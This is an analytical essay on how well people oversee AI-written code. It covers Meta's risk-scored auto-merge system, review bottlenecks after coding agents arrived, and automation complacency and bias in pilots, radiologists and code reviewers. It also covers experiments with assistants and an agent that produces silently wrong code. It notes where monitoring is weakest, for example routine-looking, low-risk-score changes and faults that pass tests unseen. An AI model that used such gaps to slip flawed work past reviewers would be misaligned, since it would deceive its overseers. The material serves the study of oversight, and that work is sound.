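An obvious improvement is to read the riskiest code first instead of choosing code at random. Meta, which owns Facebook, uses a trained model to score every proposed change by how likely it is to cause trouble in production. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the score's aim with the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. If the ten reviewers had such a score, and the riskiest tenth of changes made up a tenth of the lines, they could read those 2,000 lines first and then 4,000 of the other 18,000. The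 code they read would contain 69% of the faults, and they would find 34% of all faults, more than double the original figure, in the same time.

They could also spend all 20 hours on the riskiest 2,000 lines, reading 100 lines an hour. That works better than spreading the hours out if the slower pace raises their hit rate above about 57%. The table compares these choices and two ways the score could work less well than expected. All the inputs are invented except the 10% and 60%.

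| How the ten reviewers spend their 20 hours | Faults in the code they read | Faults they find |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 6,000 lines at random | 30% | 15% |
| Riskiest tenth first, then a random part of the rest | 69% | 34% |
| Only the riskiest tenth, slowly, with an 80% hit rate | 60% | 48% |
| Riskiest tenth of changes contains 30% of the lines | 60% | 30% |
| Riskiest tenth is hard to read, with a 25% hit rate there | 69% | 19% |

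The last row is the most worrying, because code tends to be risky for the same reasons that it is hard to read. In that row the score works perfectly, yet reviewers do only slightly better than if they had picked code at random.

All of this also assumes that the score ranks the right faults highly. Meta's score is trained mainly on production incidents, which are failures that somebody noticed and recorded. The refund function has never caused one. It is two lines long and resembles thousands of harmless changes, so a score of this kind would probably put it near the bottom. As a company relies more on such a score, more of its undetected faults will be ones the score ranks low. Someone making a deliberately harmful change would also want it to look routine. It is therefore worth reading some low-scoring code at random, even though this finds fewer faults per hour.

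### When code outruns its reviewers

Figures from Meta suggest that the capacity sum is conservative. Adams and colleagues report that lines per change submitted and merged by a person rose by 105.9% in a year, and that changes per developer rose by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the second increase to AI agents. If both figures cover roughly the same changes, each developer was producing about three times as many lines as a year earlier. In the capacity sum, tripling the code while keeping the same ten reviewers cuts the share of faults they find from 15% to 5%. The share of Meta's changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, though Adams and colleagues don't say by how much, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

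A company in this position can let the changes wait, read each one less closely, or let some through unread. The best evidence on waiting comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the economists Chen and Stratton (2026). They had records of about 300 million work events, such as code submissions, finished tasks and calendar meetings, from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare each firm's change after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that hadn't adopted yet or never did.

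Coding agents increased lines of code written by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but finished tasks and finished projects rose only slightly, by amounts that chance could explain. Chen and Stratton checked whether tasks had become bigger, which would hide a real gain, and found no sign of it. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review had become the bottleneck.

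Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) slightly overstates this result. Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase in output of more than 12%, but not a smaller increase that most managers would still value. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang also find that human bottlenecks shrink AI's gains before software reaches users. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, a low value. At zero, the two would only work in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, and at one or more they could replace each other fairly easily.

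A review queue is bad for productivity but mildly reassuring for oversight, because code that is waiting for a reviewer hasn't shipped. The extra comments and revisions also suggest that people were still finding things to object to, though we can't tell from them whether agents' code had more faults or was just harder to follow.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. Ten months later, they had nearly done so. The volume of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

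| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Review by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month throughout, while silently approving roughly twice as many as before. It looks as if each person had a fixed amount of real reviewing to give, and almost everything beyond that became a click. That reading is a guess, since an engineer can study a change for an hour and find nothing to say. But typical changes had also grown, from 35 lines to 61, and it would be odd if people had twice as many larger changes to read and still read them as closely. (Reviewers' attention can also fade for reasons that have nothing to do with workload.)

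The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, and after an AI-labelled change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is weak evidence because both measures count only faults that somebody noticed within a short time. The results would also look like this if human review had never caught many serious defects at this company, in which case cutting it would have done little harm. Bacchelli and Bird's findings at Microsoft make that more plausible than it sounds.

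### Choosing what people still read

Meta has gone furthest in deliberately letting changes through without a person reading them. Its system, RADAR, sends each change through a series of filters. The first filters exclude certain categories, including open-source code and code covered by US financial-reporting law. The next filter is the risk score. An AI reviewer then reads the change and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that everything in it is on a list of safe types, such as removing dead code or adding tests. The change must also pass automated checks such as the test suite. If it fails any of these steps, it goes to a person.

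Trusted automated sources get more freedom than people do. By default, a change written by a person qualifies only if its risk score is among the safest 5%. A change by an AI agent qualifies if it is among the safest 50%, provided the agent follows standard instructions that have a clean record. The record must cover each kind of task separately, and requires 60 days without a production incident, with few reversals and few rejections by human reviewers. This is sensible for routine work such as removing dead code, where each change is much like the last, but a track record is much weaker evidence about a new feature.

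RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and that engineers reversed them at a third of the rate. These differences are weak evidence that RADAR reviews code well, because it picks the changes least likely to cause trouble, and those should cause less trouble whoever reviews them. The comparison also covers all the changes RADAR reviewed, including some 200,000 that it didn't merge. The figures do show that the sorting works reasonably well for faults that cause incidents. Domain experts also examined RADAR's incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, though the footnote reporting this is unclear.

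Other teams choose what people read by subject. On Fung's team, Claude handles style, tests and ordinary bugs, and people read the code that needs their expertise. Security specialists look at sensitive code and trust boundaries, where a program accepts data from untrusted sources. Lawyers decide how much legal risk to take. The post calls this the team's new norm, which is weaker than a rule that blocks a merge until the code's owner has read it. Expert review isn't in its short list of non-negotiable principles, and Fung expects the division of labour to change as models improve.

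Choosing which changes people read by subject has different weaknesses from choosing them by risk score. If someone from billing had to read every change to billing code, a person who knows what the company promised would see the refund function, however harmless the change looked. But the same rule would waste that person's time on hundreds of trivial edits, which a risk score is meant to avoid. It also works only if somebody knew in advance that the subject mattered. Meta combines a risk score with a rule of this kind, its exclusion of financial-reporting code, and this seems better than either method alone.

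### What review is for

Deciding which code to leave unread is harder if review does more than find faults. Brian Houck, who studies developer productivity at the company DX, and Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, argued about this on a panel and then in print in the summer of 2026. Houck holds that review is also how teams share knowledge, teach junior engineers and come to feel that the code belongs to all of them, and that automating it to clear the queue would lose these benefits without anyone deciding to give them up. Houck wants smaller changes with better explanations, and wants AI to take over the routine checks so that people can spend their review time on judgment. Houck attributes much of the overload to bad habits that predate AI, citing a 2016 survey of 911 Microsoft developers in which only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description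 of the code they sent for review.

Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, wants the same benefits but thinks review is a poor way to get them, because it comes after the decisions. Laycock argues that teams should discuss alternatives before building any of them, and that juniors learn more from working beside an experienced engineer than from reading that engineer's finished code. Laycock writes that "We need engineers to understand systems, not diffs" (a diff lists the lines that a change adds and removes). The article recommends that teams design together, turn their important constraints into automated checks, and keep human review for exceptions, such as a major change to the architecture, an unfamiliar part of a critical system, or a change the team isn't confident about.

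Houck and Laycock disagree less than their titles suggest. Houck praises RADAR, which merges hundreds of thousands of changes without a human reading them, and Laycock still wants people to look at the dangerous ones. They differ on whether a team should build its understanding through review, as Houck argues, or through pairing, as Laycock does, and neither compares teams that do one with teams that do the other. Bacchelli and Bird's study supports Houck's claim that review spreads knowledge, but it doesn't show that review does so better than pairing. Laycock's case rests on experience with people writing code together. Two engineers who sit together and send requests to an agent may learn much less, if they are like the agent users in Balepur and colleagues' experiment.

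Laycock has the better argument about timing, at least for faults like the one in the refund function. A half-hour design session would probably settle that refunds follow calendar months, whereas someone reading the code afterwards might never think to ask. But if the agent then writes code that divides by 30 anyway, someone who remembers the session still has to look at the code, or at a February refund, to catch the mistake.

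## Why people stop checking a system that is usually right

The same reviewer, with the same skill, finds a smaller share of faults when faults are rare, or when a machine that is usually right has already given a result. The capacity calculation used a fixed hit rate for every reviewer, so it doesn't account for this. Pilots and radiologists faced these conditions long before programmers did, so most of the evidence comes from studies using flight simulators and medical images.

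### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely, usually because it has been reliable. For example, an overseer who has merged a hundred good changes from a coding agent might stop opening the billing files. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. An overseer with this bias might open the refund function, read the agent's note that it handles early cancellation correctly, and approve it without trying a date in February.

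Researchers mostly treated complacency and bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments on both and explained them largely by attention. Complacency appears when manual work competes with the automated task for attention, because people attend to the tasks that only they can do and neglect the one that the machine seems to be handling. Bias depends on similar processes, since someone who has a recommendation may not look for contrary evidence, or may look at it without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are prone to both problems, that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that training and instructions can't prevent bias. The claim about training is a little too strong, as one of the experiments below shows.

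### In the flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the founding experiment. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which they were supposed to catch. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

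After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine's reliability kept changing. The constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so the lapses apparently came from the routine's steadiness and not just from good performance. When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the steering and fuel tasks, leaving only monitoring, people detected failures very efficiently whatever the routine's reliability. They were able to monitor the routine well, but did it less well when they had other tasks.

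That experiment compared different kinds of automation, while *Automation*, Skitka's report to the American space agency NASA, compared automation with none. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told them the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

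Students without an aid responded 97% of the time to the six events that the aid missed. The report gives 65% for students who had one, although its average of 2.44 missed events out of six implies 59%. The students' misses were omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the aid didn't report it. The aid's wrong instructions led to commission errors, in which a person follows bad advice. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though a gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one.

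They did this even though they thought the aid was fallible. It announced 94% of events, and they guessed about 81%. Those who said the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, while those who thought it gave more bad instructions made fewer. (One sentence in the report states this second link the wrong way round.) So a person can have a low opinion of a machine and still rely on it, and overseers who say they don't trust the agent have told us little about how they review its work.

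Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about 6 on the 12 where it was wrong. But if a mistake on those 12 events did twice as much harm as a mistake on the others, the students would have been better off without the aid. For an overseer, the errors the machine misses are usually the harmful ones, because the machine has already handled the rest.

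### Adding a second person

Many software teams ask for two approvals on a worrying change. Skitka tested the equivalent by comparing 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs missed as many events as the individuals. On average, people missed 1.85 (31%) of the six events that the aid failed to announce. If the members of each pair had watched independently, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time, an improvement that would have been hard to overlook with 48 pairs. Pairs also followed wrong instructions as often as individuals did.

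The co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to do while they watched. That makes the result less surprising, but it also makes the situation more like an office, where the second reviewer has their own work. Earlier research on social loafing had also found that people often try less hard when they share responsibility with others.

In the same experiment, some students were told that they could verify the aid's output and others that they had to. A third group was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" also appeared beside every instruction from the aid. The prompt made no difference, and the order to verify made no reliable difference. Students taught about the errors followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training, but they missed just as many of the events that the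 aid failed to announce. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the published account of the experiment, also reports this pattern.

The difference makes sense because a wrong instruction appears on the screen, where a person who knows about automation bias can question it. When the aid fails to announce an event, that person sees no instruction to question. In the refund example, a warning about bias might lead an overseer to question the agent's claim that refunds work in February, but it won't help much if the agent never mentioned February.

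Professional pilots make these errors as well. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. Making some of them more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only in a later analysis, and conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. When pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were also likely to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that were never there. An overseer's sincere memory of checking something is therefore poor evidence that they did.

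In process control, where operators run a plant from its displays, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) measured the checking itself in *Misuse of automated decision aids*. Their 24 participants ran a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do about them. The researchers recorded how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis people actually looked up. They looked up too little, and when the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, those who followed it tended to be the ones who had been checking least. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, though still not fully. (Software teams can do something similar by planting faults for reviewers to find.)

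### Rare faults are easier to miss

People miss things that seldom appear even when they have no machine to rely on, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for a target, much as an airport screener searches a bag. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. According to Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, rarity typically lowers both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, which suggests that people demand more evidence before reporting a target and stop searching sooner.

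Some of the misses are hasty key presses, which people correct when they can change their last answer. But the effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes that Wolfe and other researchers tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that raised detection was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether their answers were right, and it also produced more false alarms.

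The rarity of each type of target matters as well as the rarity of targets in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of items of the kinds that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items of the kinds that turned up less than 0.15% of the time, even though they were finding illegal items regularly. A code reviewer may be in the same position. Someone who flags a clumsy name or a missing test every few minutes has good reason to feel alert, but that is weak evidence that they would notice a rare error, such as a mistake about the length of February.

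As better coding agents make faults rarer, reviewers catch a smaller share of them, but the 2005 figures imply that far fewer faults get through overall. If 500 changes in 1,000 are faulty, reviewers miss 35 of them. If 10 are faulty, they miss only 3. Review still adds less as faults become rarer, and an organisation that expects its reviewers to catch 93% of the remaining faults, because they did so when faults were common, will overestimate how many they catch.

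### Why reviewers dismiss alarms

An obvious remedy is to have a program check the changes and alert a person when it finds a problem, but most of its alerts can be false. Suppose an automated checker examines 1,000 changes, 10 of which are faulty, with the same rates as the reviewer in the earlier example (a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%). It flags 7 of the 10 faulty changes and about 50 of the 990 sound ones. The person who investigates these 57 or so flags finds that only about one in eight is a real fault.

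Most of this comes from the rarity of faults, as the table shows for the same checker.

| Faulty changes per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 45 | 61% |
| 20 | 14 | 49 | 22% |
| 10 | 7 | about 50 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.7 | about 50 | 1.4% |

The number of false alarms is about the same in every row because nearly all the changes are sound. As an agent improves, its overseer gets about as many alarms as before but finds fewer real faults behind them.

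The reviewer in the third row has about an even chance of finding that the first five flags they investigate are all false. If each flag takes 20 minutes, checking all 57 takes 19 hours and turns up seven faults. Someone who dismisses every flag at a glance is right seven times out of eight and saves about half a working week, and nobody will complain until one of the seven faults causes trouble. A reviewer doesn't have to be lazy to drift into this, because each false alarm adds to accurate evidence that flags usually mean nothing.

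A less sensitive checker can therefore work better. Suppose the reviewer has become so sceptical that they recognise only half of the real faults the checker flags. They then catch 3.5 of the 10 faulty changes on average. If the team set the checker to flag only the most likely faults, it might find 50% of all faults with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. It would then raise about ten flags, half of them real, and a reviewer who took them all seriously would catch five faults. The second pair of rates is invented, and a real checker may not offer such a good trade-off. But a team that compares checkers only by their hit rates will tend to pick one with so many false alarms that its reviewers ignore it.

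### Radiologists with a wrong second opinion

Mammography, or X-ray screening for breast cancer, is the best-studied case of experts working with a fallible AI adviser. The cancers radiologists look for are also very rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

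| Experience of radiologist | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging notes, however, that Dratsch and colleagues didn't have the radiologists read without the suggestions. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to begin with, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the drop in accuracy the bad advice caused.

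AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a small experiment from July 2026 in which ten readers examined 60 cases without help and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39%. Where the AI marked something harmless, readers did better with it, correctly clearing 39% of the cases instead of 21%. So readers were willing to overrule the AI's marks, but they were less likely to find a cancer themselves when it marked nothing.

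Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers using the AI fixed their gaze on the cancers it had missed about 6% less often than when unaided, and for about 4% less time each time. Those differences fit the idea that the readers paid less attention, but they seem too small to explain why the detection rate fell by nearly half. The readers may also have seen the same shadow as before and judged it differently, taking the lack of an AI mark as a sign that it was harmless. That would be a fair inference in ordinary screening, where nearly all the women whose images a decent AI leaves unmarked have no cancer, but it was a bad one in this experiment because the researchers had chosen 14 cancers that the AI missed and only six healthy cases that it correctly left unmarked.

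Both experiments concentrate on the AI's mistakes, and neither can show whether radiologists are better off with AI in practice. The best evidence on that is the Swedish trial that Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every image. The AI sorted examinations into those for one radiologist and those for two, and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas.

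Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, so the extra detections didn't come from flagging more healthy women. The trial's main measure, cancers found between screenings, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Chance could explain that difference, but the result rules out AI being more than about 18% worse. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work for radiologists.

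The trial's result is compatible with the experiments. Suppose an AI marks 85% of cancers, and radiologists act on 88% of the marked ones but only 39% of the others. They catch 81% overall, more than the trial's radiologists caught without AI, even though they miss most of the cancers that the AI doesn't mark. The 39% comes from the eye-tracking experiment and the other two inputs are invented, but the example shows that automation can be well worth having even when automation bias is severe. Skitka's students likewise scored better overall with the aid but worse on the events it missed.

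A software team can reasonably adopt an AI tool because it finds more faults in total. But the team can't describe its human reviewers as an independent safeguard against the faults the tool misses, because those are the faults the tool makes reviewers least likely to catch.

### When checking less is reasonable

In 2000 the engineers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a person can monitor a machine well and still miss its failures. Nobody can watch everything at once, so a sensible operator checks each display as often as its reliability and importance warrant. A reliable system needs few checks. Even an ideal operator will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails, so a missed failure doesn't show that the operator was complacent. To show that, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have looked and find that they looked less often.

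In Skitka's experiment, a gauge that entered its red zone returned to normal after ten seconds. Someone who glanced at it every 15 seconds would catch about two thirds of these events, close to what the students with the aid achieved. If the aid let them spend the time saved on something more useful, checking every 15 seconds might have been a good choice.

Choosing what to check follows the same logic. A check is worth making when

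chance of a fault × hit rate × harm from the fault > cost of the check

If a check takes $20 of a reviewer's time and catches 70% of faults, and one change in 100 is faulty, checking pays when a fault would do more than about $2,900 of harm. If one change in 1,000 is faulty, the harm has to exceed about $29,000. On money alone, a company that overpays a few hundred customers by a dollar each February would be right not to look for the error. Much of what looks like complacency may also come from more complex ways of deciding under uncertainty, which depend on the case, the person's skill and how the computer presents its advice (Alberdi, 2009).

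The objection is correct as a point of method, but it explains some of the results better than others. Skitka's students with the aid steered no better than those without it, and said the task was just as difficult and took as much effort. If they had moved their attention from the gauges to something more valuable, the results don't show what it was. The students' response to the wrong instructions is even harder to explain as rational sampling. They knew from each instruction exactly when to look, and a glance at a gauge they knew to be accurate would have shown them that the instruction was wrong.

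*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to calculate how much checking is ideal in this kind of flight simulation. It assigned penalties to different ways of dividing attention and found that the same strategy was best however reliable the automation was. In earlier data, people using automation whose reliability was constant and high had chosen a strategy with a larger penalty than necessary. But their strategy improved over time, when growing complacency should have made it worse, so they may have still been learning how to divide their attention.

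Rational sampling differs from complacency in what changes a person's checking. A rational sampler checks a payment system more than a page of staff birthdays, even if the same agent wrote both and has the same record on both. They also check more after an unexpected failure, or after the agent's developer releases a new version, because the old record may no longer apply. A complacent overseer checks everything a little less each month. Recording which files a person opens and which tests they run might distinguish the two, which counting the faults they miss can't do.

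Skipping a check may also be sensible for the reviewer but bad for everyone else. The check takes up the reviewer's own afternoon, while any harm from skipping it falls on the customers or the company.

Rational sampling also requires a fair estimate of how often the system fails, which is very hard to get when defects are silent. Suppose an overseer has approved 200 of an agent's changes without hearing of a fault. If every fault came to light, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of changes are faulty. If only one fault in ten comes to light, the same record is compatible with a fault rate of about 15%, so an overseer who reasons sensibly from what they see could still be wrong by a factor of ten. If they respond by checking less, they will discover even fewer faults, and the record will look better still.

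### What carries over to software

In the 1993 study, people became complacent when other work competed with monitoring, and programmers work under the same condition. They review code in between writing requests, answering messages and building their own features, and the pressure is growing. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which merged pull requests rose 98% and review time rose 91%. Setting aside an hour only for review would come closer to the condition in which people monitored well.

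Reviewers can reread code because, unlike a gauge reading, it doesn't change while they check it, but this helps less than one might hope. People miss rare targets in mammograms and in the images used in low-prevalence experiments, even though these also stay in view until the viewer moves on. Wolfe (2022) compares such errors with the typos that people overlook in their own papers, which suggests that text is no safer than pictures.

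Software is in some ways harder to monitor than a cockpit. Skitka's students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge that was always right, and many still didn't. Code has no such gauge, so to check the refund function, someone has to find out what the company promised, choose a date and work out the right answer. If people skip checks that take a second, they will presumably skip ones that take an hour. Radiologists can also learn about their misses, since many overlooked cancers produce symptoms within a couple of years, whereas a customer may never complain about a refund that is a dollar too high.

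The AI in the Swedish trial also gave an opinion on images it had no part in making, whereas a coding agent reports on its own work. When the agent says its code is correct, it can be repeating the mistake it made in the code. The trial is therefore better evidence about adding a separate AI reviewer than about trusting the agent that did the work.

It is less clear whether the unevenness of coding agents keeps their overseers alert. An agent may do a difficult task well and then fail at an easy one, and changing reliability did keep people watchful in the flight simulator. But those people could see the failures by looking at the display. When an agent's defects are silent, its overseer sees neat changes and passing tests whether or not the code is sound, so the agent's reliability seems constant.

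The low-prevalence experiments apply least directly to code review. A weapon in a suitcase is recognizable on sight, and so are some programming faults, such as a minus sign where there should be a plus. But the number 30 in the refund function doesn't look wrong. More attention helps with faults like that only if it leads the reviewer to ask what the number is supposed to mean.

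## What people check when an AI assistant writes the code

Since 2021, when GitHub released a preview of Copilot, programmers have worked with AI systems that write code. Copilot was then a completion tool that suggested the next few lines in grey while the programmer typed. The programmer accepted them with a keystroke or kept typing. Researchers soon began to study what people checked before and after accepting. Much of the early work was about security, because these tools learn from public code, a lot of which is insecure.

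### Early experiments on insecure code

The first of these studies did not involve programmers checking the code. For *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues wrote 89 unfinished programs and had Copilot complete each one up to 25 times. About 40% of the 1,689 usable results were vulnerable. They designed each program to invite a particular weakness, so the 40% is not an estimate for ordinary code. The tools also improved. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication in which the insecure share fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. Neither study measured how many weaknesses a programmer would have missed.

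In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, most of them students, five short tasks in which security mattered. They randomly assigned 33 to work with an AI assistant in a separate panel and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web.

| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
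| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in the language C | 21% | 14% |

The folder task shows how a check can miss a problem. The function had to open files inside a folder called /safedir and refuse all others. The assistant often suggested testing whether the file's path began with "/safedir". This will seem to work to someone who tries one file inside the folder and one outside. But ".." in a path means "go up one level", so /safedir/../payroll.txt begins with "/safedir" and still leads out of the folder. Participants who handled this safely tended to know about the problem already or to discover it while searching the web, and people with an assistant may have searched less.

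On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Those who trusted the assistant most did worst. On the folder task, participants with insecure answers rated their trust in it at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers. One participant wrote tests for the message-signing code and submitted it after they passed. The code was insecure, but the tests checked only whether it worked.

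The security result is less certain than its many citations suggest. When Perry and colleagues combined the five tasks and adjusted for people's training and experience, the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The comparison group had 14 people, so each person accounts for about 7 percentage points of that group's result.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found a much smaller effect, if any. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 C functions for a shopping list, and half of the students got short suggestions from an AI model as they typed. Three researchers then read all the code together to find security bugs. The team tested whether they could rule out an increase of more than 10% in severe bugs per line. They narrowly could for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but not quite for functions that also passed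 their tests (p = 0.06). The researchers chose the 10% as a tolerance, although *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* reports it as a measured increase. Compiling functions had about 2.2 severe bugs each with suggestions and 2.1 without.

### Why the two experiments differ

The assistant did different work in the two experiments. Perry and colleagues' participants could copy a whole answer, including its choice of library or cipher, and an unsafe choice worked as well as a safe one. Someone without an assistant had to find a library, and might read in its documentation that it wasn't secure. Sandoval and colleagues' students typed about 60% of the code themselves, and that part contained 63% of the bugs, so the suggestions were about as faulty as the students' own work and would not have changed the total much.

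The programming language also matters. C programmers manage memory by hand, and both groups of students made mistakes constantly. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm on their one C task. Their assistant used a more capable model, so a worse tool is unlikely to explain why they found more harm overall.

Neither experiment can separate these explanations. My best reading of the two is that an assistant harms oversight most when it makes a decision the person would otherwise have had to look into.

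### From suggestions to finished changes

Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion before they have fully checked it. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), 21 programmers watched recordings of their own Copilot sessions and labelled what they were doing in each segment, 3,137 in all. One label, "deferring thought for later", meant accepting a suggestion without fully checking it and planning to check it later. This can be sensible, because accepted code appears in colour, which makes it easier to read, and several lines are easier to judge together than one at a time. When the researchers counted such hidden work, their estimate of the time programmers spent dealing with suggestions nearly doubled.

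With coding agents, people check even later. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) dates the shift towards these agents to 2024 and 2025. Some developers stopped reading the code and judged it only by running it, a practice that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named "vibe coding" in February 2025.

A completion tool suggests a few lines within code the programmer is already thinking about. An agent returns a whole change, and the person makes one decision about all of it. The agent has usually run the tests and fixed whatever failed, so the remaining faults are mostly ones the tests don't catch.

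People who delegate coding to an AI may still read the code. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), programmers without AI checked their work often and briefly, while those with AI finished the earlier stages faster and had more time left for checking. Of 16 who left the implementation to the AI, 11 spent the checking stage examining the code by hand, partly to see whether it followed the approach they had in mind.

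### An agent that is sometimes silently wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how people supervise an agent. In the study, 36 people used a coding agent to build six small Python features of the kind a gym might need. Six were beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced.

For each feature, participants read a brief and asked the agent to write a function. They could then read or edit the code, run it on their own inputs, or ask the agent about it. Before they could hand it in, the code had to pass "pre-merge" checks whose contents they couldn't see. They were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality, and that passing them didn't guarantee the code met every requirement.

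The agent's code was correct, silently wrong or visibly failing. Silently wrong code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Visibly failing code did not pass the checks and had a comment noting the problem. Each person saw all three kinds in the first round and again, with different tasks, in the second. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done.

People readily noticed the visible failures. Of the 71 silent-defect cases with a usable result, they resolved 28, or 39%.

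| What the function should do | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class onward | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Build a queue from waiting-list requests | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
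| Merge duplicate class tags | Ends up treating "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up each member's charges | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

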